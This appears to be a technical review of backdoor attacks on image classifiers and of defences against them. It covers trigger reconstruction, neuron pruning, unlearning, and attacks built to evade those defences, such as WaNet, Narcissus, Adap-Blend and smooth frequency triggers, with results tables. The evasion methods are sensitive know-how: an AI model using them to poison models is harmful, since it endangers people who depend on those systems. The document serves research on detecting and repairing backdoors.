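Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored models were made with the BadNets attack, using a white square covering roughly 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were made with the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the model. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2, but very few models were tested.

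They then used the reconstructed trigger to repair the models, a step they called unlearning. They added it to a fifth of the images in a small clean training set, kept the correct labels and trained each model for one pass through that data. As a control, they repeated the training with clean images only.

| Model | Mask norm of real trigger | Mask norm of reconstruction | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | ASR after clean training only |
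|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

The last column seems to contradict Fine-Pruning's results on faces. Both papers used the YouTube Face data and a network design called DeepID, but clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor entirely in Fine-Pruning and left an ASR of 95.1% in Wang and colleagues' paper. The triggers differed, and so did the amount of training. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained until the network stopped improving, whereas Wang and colleagues made a single pass over a tenth of the data. A report that fine-tuning works or fails therefore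 means little unless it also gives the amount of training. Wang and colleagues also tried Fine-Pruning on their traffic-sign model, and the model's accuracy dropped rapidly.

The reconstruction is smaller than the real trigger in every row. For the BadNets models it appeared in the right place with some pixels missing. For the Trojan Attack models it was in a different place, looked different and was less than a sixth of the size. Wang and colleagues also tried pruning the neurons that responded most to the reconstruction. In the Trojan Square model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the ASR to 10.1% for the reconstructed trigger, but it was still 87.3% for the real one. A defender who had only the reconstruction to test with would have thought the repair had largely worked. Unlearning did not have this problem, though it lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on traffic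 signs.

### Where the search fails

Wang and colleagues looked for the limits of their own method:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs, the index fell below the threshold once the white square was larger than 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on digits and 39% on YouTube faces. It depends on how large the masks of clean classes are, and these tend to grow with the number of classes.
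- **Many targets.** With separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, small masks were no longer exceptional. The search still reconstructed every trigger, so only the outlier test had failed.
- **Several triggers for one target.** Nine squares in different positions all led to the same class, and each run found only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair reduced the ASR of all nine below 5%.
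- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** The defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

Because each search is slow, running all of them on the 1,283-class model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early cut this to 1.3 hours and gave a nearly identical index for the target class.

Independent tests found a tighter size limit. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with one type of network. The method detected every backdoor when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. The result also depended on the random starting point. In a model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, 60% of the searches produced something close to the rectangle. The other 40% produced a pattern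 that probably represents a wing, a real feature of airplanes that can legitimately lead the network to predict "airplane".

Liu, Lee and colleagues described their results as consistent with the original Neural Cleanse paper, but this is hard to reconcile with that paper's success on traffic signs, where it detected triggers covering up to 19% of the image. CIFAR-10 has fewer classes, which would lower the largest trigger size the method can detect. However, Neural Cleanse also missed 22% to 40% of the models that Liu, Lee and colleagues trained on the same traffic signs, with triggers covering about 6% of the image. Differences in the networks, triggers and search settings may all have contributed to the discrepancy.

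### Stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, begins its search inside the network. Liu, Lee and colleagues reasoned that a successful backdoor teaches the network to treat the trigger as a very strong feature of the target class, and that one neuron would probably represent it. Setting that neuron to the right value should produce the target class whatever the image shows. Their scan needs only one clean image per class:

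1. Run an image through the network and record the activations.
2. Choose a neuron, hold the others in its layer at their recorded values, and vary its activation while recording the score of every class.
3. For each class, note how far the score rises above its original value. Repeat with the other images and keep the smallest rise, because a backdoor should work on all of them.
4. Subtract the second-largest rise among the classes from the largest. The ten neurons with the biggest differences become candidates.
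5. For each candidate, search for a mask and pattern that raise its activation, change the rest of the layer as little as possible and stay within a size limit. Then measure how often the result sends clean images to one class.

The subtraction removes neurons that represent shared features. If a neuron raises "deer" by 9 and "horse" by 8.5, the difference is 0.5, and the neuron probably responds to something the two animals have in common. If it raises "deer" by 9 and nothing else by more than 1, the difference is at least 8.

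The reconstruction step is needed because artificial stimulation can set a neuron to values that no image produces. In a backdoored digit model, Liu, Lee and colleagues found a harmless neuron whose stimulation curve resembled the compromised neuron's. No input raised the harmless neuron above 1.8, which was too low to affect the predicted class, while a triggered input raised the compromised neuron to 10.4.

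### Why ABS needs continuous activations

The stimulation step draws a curve of each class's score against one neuron's activation x. In the next layer, every neuron computes

$$g(x) = \max(0,\; wx + c)$$

where w is the connecting weight and c collects everything held constant. This function is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping line on the other, with no jump between them. Later layers add such functions together and apply ReLU again, so the final curve is a chain of straight segments that join end to end.

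A network with k further layers of N neurons may have on the order of N^k bends, and computing them all exactly took hours on a large network. ABS therefore samples the curve, evaluating the scores at spaced values of x and adding points wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie close to a straight line. A narrow peak could still fall between two samples, so ABS samples different classes at offset points and, when it finds a bend in one class's curve, examines the others more closely.

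Liu, Lee and colleagues justify sampling by the curve's continuity. If the activation function jumped, samples on either side of a narrow interval would reveal little about what happens inside it. This is an obstacle for spiking neural networks (SNNs), which researchers often use with event cameras. Neurons in an SNN send binary spikes, so at any moment a neuron is at 0 or 1 and a defender has no intermediate values to sweep. A defender could vary how often the neuron fires over time, but that would be a different test from the one Liu, Lee and colleagues validated for ABS.

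### How well ABS worked

Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than earlier papers had used. They scored each model by the share of clean images it assigned to one class when the best reconstructed trigger was applied. Most backdoored models scored 100%, and the lowest score, 77%, was for a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a bomb sticker.

For two of the four network designs on CIFAR-10, the highest score among clean models was 80%, above the lowest score of a backdoored model, so a single cut-off for all models would misclassify some of them. The scores separate well within a given task, since the clean counterpart of that traffic-sign detector scored only 5%, but a defender needs clean models of the same kind to know this. In some clean CIFAR-10 models, the reconstructed "trigger" looked like a pair of antlers, and the network classified any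 image containing it as a deer.

ABS did better than Neural Cleanse in the paper's comparison, but the margin is less certain than it looks because the two methods were measured differently. The ABS figures are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, while the Neural Cleanse figures are shares of models detected. On CIFAR-10 models with patches or other pixel patterns as triggers, the paper lists 98% to 100% for ABS. For Neural Cleanse, it lists 60% to 73% with the full training set and 7% to 27% with one image per class. ABS was clearly faster on models with many classes. It scanned a 2,622-class face model in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96.

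Liu, Lee and colleagues' own results show that ABS depends on the size limit the defender sets for the reconstructed trigger, although they described it as indifferent to trigger size. The score was 33% when the limit was 6% of the image and the real trigger covered 14%, but it was always 85% or more when the limit was at least as large as the trigger. They also trained models to spread the backdoor over several neurons or to reduce the difference between clean and triggered activations. ABS still detected these adaptive attacks, but it had to examine 40 candidates instead of 10.

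### The compactness assumption

Neural Cleanse relies on the backdoor trigger changing few pixels, while ABS and Fine-Pruning rely on the backdoor using few neurons. A backdoor can meet one of these conditions and not the other. Liu, Lee and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers, one yellowish and one almost black and white. A filter changes the whole image, and Neural Cleanse caught only 17% to 33% of these models even with the full training set. ABS reached an average score of 90% or more after they replaced its mask and pattern with a simple image transformation, because a single neuron still responded to the filter. The backdoor in the pruning-aware attack also uses a small share of the neurons, but the model uses the same ones to classify clean images, so a defender can't cut them out.

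A trigger that covers the whole image does not necessarily defeat Neural Cleanse. The faint overlay that Chen, Liu and colleagues used fits the equation for x', with every mask value equal to the blend ratio α. On a 32×32 image, α = 0.1 gives a mask norm of 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102, which would fall among those of the clean classes in the worked example above. At α = 0.02 the norm would be about 20, and the target class would stand out. WaNet's warp is harder to reconstruct because it moves pixels instead of adding a pattern. Its effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels, so no single m and Δ can reproduce it on every image. Xu and Koffas (2025) likewise write in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that methods like Neural Cleanse do well against BadNets and Blended but may not be effective against WaNet. Abbasi and colleagues note that reconstruction also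 struggles with sample-specific triggers, which have no shared pattern to recover.

Attackers have little need for a small trigger. Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers would keep it small to avoid notice, but Liu, Lee and colleagues pointed out that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, when noticing it may be too late. The assumption that backdoors leave identifiable neurons has held up better. Xu and Koffas examined twelve attacks, most of them newer than these defences, and found that even those designed to be stealthy in the image or in the features left prominent backdoor neurons. Later pruning methods look for such neurons with more direct tests than average activation on clean images.

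## Triggers designed against the first defences, 2019–2023

The first defences relied on regularities in the early attacks: a small fixed trigger, false labels, and poisoned images that formed their own group in feature space. From 2020, researchers built attacks that removed these regularities one at a time.

These attacks assume different levels of control over training. The input-aware attack and WaNet assume a malicious training provider who controls the whole training run. In Narcissus, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacker needs to control only a small share of the training data, and the victim trains the model.

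### A different trigger for every image

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on a single pattern that works on every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, built a backdoor that has no such pattern. A second network g produces a separate trigger g(x) for each image x, and the classifier f learns to respond only when the trigger and the image match. If T(x, t) is image x with trigger t on it, y its correct label and z any other image, training aims for

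$$f\big(T(x,\,g(x))\big) = y_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(T(x,\,g(z))\big) = y$$

An image with its own trigger goes to the target class y_t. The same image with another image's trigger keeps its correct label.

Nguyen and Tran's attack, which gives each image its own trigger, had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. When they put one image's trigger on another, the classifiers still labelled between 88.2% and 96.8% of the images correctly. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2, its threshold for flagging a backdoor, on all three datasets. STRIP blends each input with other images, which breaks the match between image and trigger, so the entropies of triggered images covered much the same range as those of clean ones. Fine-Pruning also failed, because clean accuracy was never much higher than the ASR at any stage of pruning.

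When Nguyen and Tran left out the second requirement, the triggers could be reused on other images, and Neural Cleanse detected the CIFAR-10 backdoor with an anomaly index of 9.43. Triggers that only look different from one another are therefore not enough to defeat its search.

Nguyen and Tran also tried smoothing the images. Heavy smoothing cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 35.2% and left the attack success rate at 99.7%. That rate may overstate how well the trigger survives smoothing, because a network that misreads most smoothed images may assign many of them to the target class even without a trigger. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. The triggers are also easy to see. Nguyen and Tran called them unnatural and left making them less noticeable to future work.

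### A warp instead of a patch

The same authors turned to visibility a year later. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bent the whole image very slightly instead of adding anything to it. Each pixel position p in the altered image takes its colour from a nearby position in the original:

$$x'(p) = x\big(p + M(p)\big)$$

M is a smooth field of small displacements. The attacker uses the same field on every image, so the trigger is fixed but not confined to one part of the image.

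WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets. To measure visibility, Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 genuine traffic signs from 25 altered ones. People misjudged 28.0% of the images in the WaNet test, where guessing would give 50%, and at most 7.7% in the tests of four earlier triggers, which included a patch and the Blended overlay. They took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with 1.4% of the blended ones. Some warped signs were recognisable by a slightly bent edge or an oval where a circle should be. WaNet's trigger was therefore not invisible to people who knew what to look for, although someone who had not been warned would probably miss more of the warped signs.

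Neural Cleanse did not flag the WaNet models, and on digits and CIFAR-10 their anomaly index was even lower than the clean models'. STRIP and Fine-Pruning also failed. Neural Cleanse had detected the first version of the attack, because the network had learned small pixel-level side effects of warping rather than the warp itself, and the search found a sparse set of points that triggered the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran solved this by also training on images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp triggered the backdoor. This requires control of at least the training set, and in their setup the attacker ran the whole training process.

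They also used a phone to photograph 50 warped images on a screen and reported an attack success rate of 96%. This is hard to reconcile with the 15.0% that Guo and Qian measured after simulated photography.

### Correct labels and few poisoned images

Correct labels deprive a defender of two clues, since both a manual check and activation clustering's retraining test look for false ones.

Clean-label attacks had been weak, however. A poisoned image labelled "bird" really does show a bird, so the network can learn the class from the bird and ignore the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, found that three earlier types of clean-label trigger had to be added to about 70% of the target class's training images to reach an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10. At that poisoning rate, accuracy on clean images of the class fell from 94% to around 85%, which a customer who checks each class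 could notice.

According to Narcissus, a network needs many examples to connect an arbitrary trigger, such as a cartoon or a white square, with a class such as birds, because the two are unrelated. The Narcissus trigger is a faint pattern optimised to look to a network like a very strong feature of the target class. The attacker needs examples of that class and some related public images, but no data from the victim's other classes.

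| Dataset | Poisoned images | ASR, Narcissus | ASR, best earlier clean-label attack | ASR, BadNets with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% | 6.0% | 88.1% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The 6.0% and 4.0% come from an attack that works on one source class only, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

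A pattern that resembles a strong class feature is close to an adversarial example and might fool an unpoisoned network. Zeng, Pan and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the poisoning is necessary. But their comparison covers eight attacks, and it is unclear which one's trigger produced that figure.

Neural Cleanse flagged no class in the poisoned CIFAR-10 model, because the trigger pattern covers the whole image and its mask was not unusually small. After the best Fine-Pruning run, the attack still succeeded 90.8% of the time, and stronger fine-tuning reduced the network to guessing. Zeng, Pan and colleagues suggest that the trigger may activate the same neurons as real birds, in which case pruning could not remove the response to the trigger without also removing the response to birds.

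Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that sets aside the training images a network fits fastest, did no better. None of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned, and the final attack success rate was 98.5%. I-BAU, which alternates between searching for a trigger and training the network to ignore it, had some effect, but its results were erratic even after 100 rounds.

### Traces in the frequency spectrum

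One simple detector, which examines an image's frequencies, caught every image with the original Narcissus trigger. It follows an idea from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021).

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes of brightness across the whole picture to fine alternation between neighbouring pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, computes how strongly each wave is present. For an image with brightness g at position (x, y) and size N₁ × N₂, the strength of the wave with frequencies (k, l) is

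$$D_{k,l} = w_k w_l \sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} g_{x,y}\,\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N_1}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)k\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N_2}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)l\Big]$$

where w_k and w_l are scaling constants. In a row of eight equally bright pixels, only the term for k = 0 is non-zero. Brighten the first pixel and all eight terms change. In natural photographs the strength falls off roughly as 1/f², so a wave with ten times the frequency is about a hundredth as strong. The high frequencies of a photograph are nearly empty, and even a small disturbance shows up there.

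A patch adds high frequencies to an image because it has sharp edges. Blending two unrelated pictures also adds them, because it makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Zeng, Park and colleagues trained a detector on the frequency spectra of clean images and of images they had disturbed with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average, although its training data included none of the real triggers. An equivalent detector that used CIFAR-10 pixels instead of spectra detected 1.4% of the BadNets images.

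The false alarms deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Half of each test set was clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the published accuracy and detection rate as 1 − (2 × accuracy − detection rate). The results for the Trojan watermark trigger are as follows.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 2% |
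| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted with 100 clean German signs | German traffic signs | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese traffic signs | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted with 100 clean Chinese signs | Chinese traffic signs | 25% |

Zeng, Park and colleagues concluded that the method transfers well after adjustment. It still catches most triggers, but it also rejects one clean sign in six, which makes it unusable in a camera system. The datasets are also all ordinary colour photographs, and what counts as an unusual spectrum depends on the data. There is no reason to expect the 1/f² rule, or a detector built on it, to work unchanged on a sensor with different noise and resolution.

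Attackers can also avoid the high frequencies. Blurring an existing trigger, a crude method, gave an average ASR of 75.5% on CIFAR-10, while a search restricted to smooth patterns reached 97.3%. Smooth triggers also defeated Meta Neural Analysis, a detector trained on many clean and backdoored models to classify whole models. Its AUROC was 0.08, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rank backdoored models as less suspicious than clean ones. Adding smooth triggers to its training raised the AUROC to 0.69. Zeng, Park and colleagues retrained their own detector in the same way, which limited the ASR of their strongest smooth trigger to 19.7%.

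A smooth version of Narcissus partly evaded the original detector, cutting the share of triggered images it caught from 100% to 59.0%. The attack success rate was 90.3%, but with 0.8% of the training set poisoned, 16 times the share in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

Other attacks write the trigger into the image's spectrum and convert the result back into an image. Changing a single frequency alters pixels throughout the image by small amounts, which makes the trigger hard to see, as *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) explains. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) chooses the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, and also proposes two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) shows that careless frequency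 triggers leave recognisable marks in the spectrum, and adds a penalty on the size of the spectral change.

### Weakening the link between trigger and label

Spectral signatures and activation clustering work only if poisoned images are separate from clean ones in feature space. Qi and colleagues considered two reasons why they usually are. The network may learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response overrides everything else in the image, or it may learn to link the trigger to the label "plane" without using any of the features by which it recognises real planes.

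An attacker can put the trigger on images from all classes but give only some of them the target label, leaving the others correctly labelled. One triggered image of a dog might be labelled "plane" and another "dog". No rule based on the trigger alone fits both, so the network has to combine the trigger with the image's content. The features of poisoned images then stay closer to those of ordinary images.

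Training the network on many triggered images that are not labelled as the target class also weakens the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensated by using weaker, varied forms of the trigger in training and a stronger one during the attack. Varying the trigger also helps the attacker by keeping the poisoned images from gathering in one cluster. Adap-Blend applies this method to an overlay and Adap-Patch to a set of patches.

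The tests on CIFAR-10 used 150 mislabelled images per attack, about 2.9% of the target class. At that share, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures requires the average features of clean and poisoned images to be about 14σ apart. The table shows how many of the mislabelled images each filter removed. The later filters SCAn and SPECTRE also analyse the features of each class, but with more refined statistics.

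| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

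After spectral filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was still 62.0% for Adap-Blend and 93.1% for Adap-Patch. The zero detection rates under activation clustering are weaker evidence, because clustering also missed all of the ordinary Blended poison. Its failure on Adap-Blend may therefore have nothing to do with the new design. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, clustering found 85.3% of the Blended poison. The SPECTRE results are more convincing because it removed nearly all the poison from the older attacks and almost none from the new ones.

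Qi and colleagues also measured the overlap directly with the silhouette score. For an image whose average distance is a to its own group (clean or poisoned) and b to the other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

BadNets averaged 0.47, which corresponds to an image being about 1.9 times as far from the other group as from its own. Adap-Blend averaged 0.11, or about 1.1 times. The gap was smaller, but a linear classifier could still find a difference when it was given labels identifying the poisoned images, and a real defender doesn't have those labels.

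Without the correctly labelled triggered images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the Adap-Blend poison. As Qi and colleagues added more of these images, the poison became harder to detect in feature space and that share fell to zero, but the ASR with no defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. Both attacks became considerably easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

The results also varied with the network and the dataset. On a VGG-16 network, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the Adap-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adap-Patch poison. On German traffic signs, they removed 43.0% and 74.4% respectively, but also removed 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE detected none of the poison from either attack on the signs, but it also missed Blended and the input-aware attack there, so the filter seems to have been poorly suited to the dataset rather than defeated by the two adaptive attacks.

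### Where older defences still worked

An attack designed to evade one family of defences can still fail against another. Qi and colleagues tested three of the 2018–2019 defences on their CIFAR-10 models, with STRIP set to reject 10% of clean images.

| Attack | ASR after Neural Cleanse | Triggered inputs STRIP caught | ASR after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 2.2% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
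| Blended | 87.5% | 14.3% | 78.1% |
| Adap-Blend | 72.4% | 7.4% | 77.5% |

For Neural Cleanse and STRIP, the shape of the trigger mattered far more than the new labelling scheme. Both defences stopped the patches but failed on the overlays. STRIP flagged a smaller share of Adap-Blend images than of clean ones, so it did worse there than random flagging would. The Blended row also counts against Xu and Koffas's remark that methods like Neural Cleanse do well on that attack, although they might if the overlay were faint enough to give a small mask.

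Adap-Patch could evade STRIP only with weaker triggers at attack time, which cut the share of images STRIP caught from 99.0% to 35.0% but also cut the ASR from 97.5% to 59.7%. Neural Attention Distillation, a newer repair method based on fine-tuning, reduced the ASR to 9.5% for Adap-Blend and 19.5% for Adap-Patch, but clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

### Hidden from people and hidden from filters

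Adap-Blend shows that a trigger can evade statistical filters and still be visible to people. At the time of attack it uses the same cartoon overlay as Blended, and people in the WaNet study recognised nearly all the blended signs as altered. The overlay in the training images is fainter and incomplete, so it may be harder to notice, but a patient inspector has a better chance of finding it than the four statistical filters, which had almost no chance.

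Results conflict on whether WaNet's warped images can be separated from clean ones in feature space. Nguyen and Tran ran the spectral-signature analysis on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images and could not separate the two groups. Qi and colleagues plotted the features of a WaNet model and found the groups clearly apart. Their model was backdoored by data poisoning alone, whereas Nguyen and Tran had controlled the training. The measurements also differed, because a spectral signature is a projection onto a single direction and would not show a gap that lies along another. WaNet's reputation as visible in feature space therefore rests on a version of the attack that Nguyen and Tran did not propose.

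## Model repair and broader trigger searches, 2020–2026

Defenders responded to attacks such as WaNet and the input-aware attack with methods that assume less about the trigger. These methods look for effects that a backdoor has on the network whatever its trigger looks like, such as neurons that can push any image towards one class, rather than for a small patch or a separate cluster of images. Most still need some clean images, and their designers tested them mainly on colour photographs.

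### Neurons that are easy to provoke

Fine-Pruning chooses which neurons to prune by their low activation on clean images, but the pruning-aware attack removes this sign. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, kept both changes within a small limit ε, and searched for the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target class, even without a trigger.

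According to Wu and Wang, a backdoor neuron outputs roughly zero on clean images but connects strongly to the target class. Slightly increasing its weights or bias can lift its output above zero, and the network then behaves as if the trigger were present.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that are sensitive in this way. Every neuron gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the defender solves

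$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\;b)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here L is the average penalty on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's value. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst small disturbance of its neurons, and α sets the balance between the two. At the end, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, leaves the others at full strength, and does no fine-tuning.

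The method needs little data because it adjusts few values. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. In networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's output, the rescaling can cancel a change to the weights and bias, so Wu and Wang disturbed the parameters of that step instead.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks by an average of 96.4 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 65.4% for the Blended overlay and 20.7% for the input-aware attack, whereas ANP brought both below 1%. The input-aware result matters more because that attack has no reusable trigger for a pixel search to find. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced ASR by an average of 94.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points.

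ANP did much worse in a broader test. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) ran it on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The median attack success rate after repair was 16.7% with 100 clean images per class and 51.4% with two per class. Wu and Wang's main results came from one dataset and one type of network, and the perturbation budget and pruning threshold that suited these may not suit others.

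### Masks that work in both directions

Dunnett and colleagues compared ANP with their own pruning method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS). They reasoned that removing the right channels should remove the backdoor, while keeping those channels and removing the ones needed for clean images should preserve it, and IMS checks for both effects.

Each channel has two learned values between 0 and 1, a and s. They determine the channel's strength in the repaired network (a′) and in an opposite network that is supposed to keep the backdoor (ā′):

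$$a' = \sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big),\qquad \bar a' = \sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Dunnett and colleagues set k to 20. If s = 0 and a = 0.9, then a′ is σ(8), or almost 1, and ā′ is almost 0, so only the repaired network keeps the channel. If a = 0.1, only the other network keeps it. If s = 1, both strengths equal 1 for any a, and the networks share the channel. Without shared channels, the network would be split into two separate halves, and probably neither would work.

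The defender has no triggered images, so IMS has to produce substitutes:

1. Choose starting values so that the repaired network agrees with the original on clean images and the opposite network does not.
2. For each clean image, search for a disturbance that changes the original network's answer and leads the opposite network to the same wrong answer. The opposite network lacks the channels most important for clean images, so this favours disturbances that work through the backdoor.
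3. Adjust the masks until the repaired network classifies the disturbed images correctly, then repeat from step 2.

IMS can use a different disturbance for each image, so it does not assume that all images share one trigger. In most tests, the model assigned the disturbed images to the attacker's target class more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the search finds the backdoor. The more often this happened, the lower the attack success rate (ASR) was after repair.

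The median ASR after repair was 4.2% with 100 clean images per class and 5.6% with two. Dunnett and colleagues also measured whether the repaired network gave the right answer on triggered images, using the recovery difference ratio:

$$\text{RDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered images after repair}}{\text{clean accuracy before repair}}$$

If a network's clean accuracy was 90% and the repaired network classifies 72% of triggered images correctly, the ratio is 0.20. The median for IMS was 0.21 with 100 images per class and 0.39 with two. So with only two images per class, the repaired network rarely gives the attacker's answer but often gives another wrong one. It also lost 17.3% of its clean accuracy.

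The results on larger photographs are mixed. Dunnett and colleagues write that IMS scales to ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, where it reduced the ASR of two attacks to below 5%. For BadNets, the ASR after repair was still 63.0% with 100 clean images per class and above 90% with ten or fewer. Success on small images may therefore not carry over to large ones, even when the trigger is a plain patch.

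### Unlearning a worst-case disturbance

Neural Cleanse repairs a model in two separate steps: it reconstructs a trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined these steps into one problem, which their algorithm, I-BAU, solves with a small set of n clean images:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

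The inner search looks for the single disturbance δ, no larger than C, that does the most damage when added to every clean image. The outer search changes the weights θ until this disturbance does little harm. Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, has the same structure but computes a separate disturbance for each image.

I-BAU's inner search pushes images away from their correct labels rather than towards a suspected target. The defender therefore doesn't have to search every class, and backdoors with many targets are no harder to handle than those with one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues report that I-BAU was more than 13 times faster than the fastest competing defence against single-target attacks, and that it still worked with 100 clean images.

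The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding δ and updating θ. When they tried this 20 times, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and varied widely between runs. One reason is that the standard method for finding a shared disturbance adds up disturbances for individual images, which can cancel out. Another is that the best δ depends on the weights, and plain alternation ignores this. I-BAU includes the dependence in its gradient:

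$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)\;+\;\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)$$

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while δ stays fixed. The second is the effect of δ changing in response. If the inner search reached a point where H was flat in δ, ∇_δH would be zero and so would the second term. A real search stops before that point, so the second term matters.

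The form of I-BAU's objective is evidently a poor guide to which triggers the method removes. The objective adds one δ to every image, which fairly describes an overlay such as Blended, but not WaNet's warp or a trigger that changes with each image. Yet *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the ASR to 0.9% for WaNet and 0.02% for the input-aware attack, but only to 26.8% for Blended.

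In neural attention distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images to serve as a teacher. The defender then trains the original to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image each layer responds most strongly. The teacher should respond less to the trigger, and the original learns this weaker response. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that NAD's success depended heavily on the attack and on how the defender augmented the clean images. In Zhu, Liang and Wu's tests, NAD left an ASR of 0.7% for WaNet and 70.8% for SSBA, an attack with sample-specific triggers.

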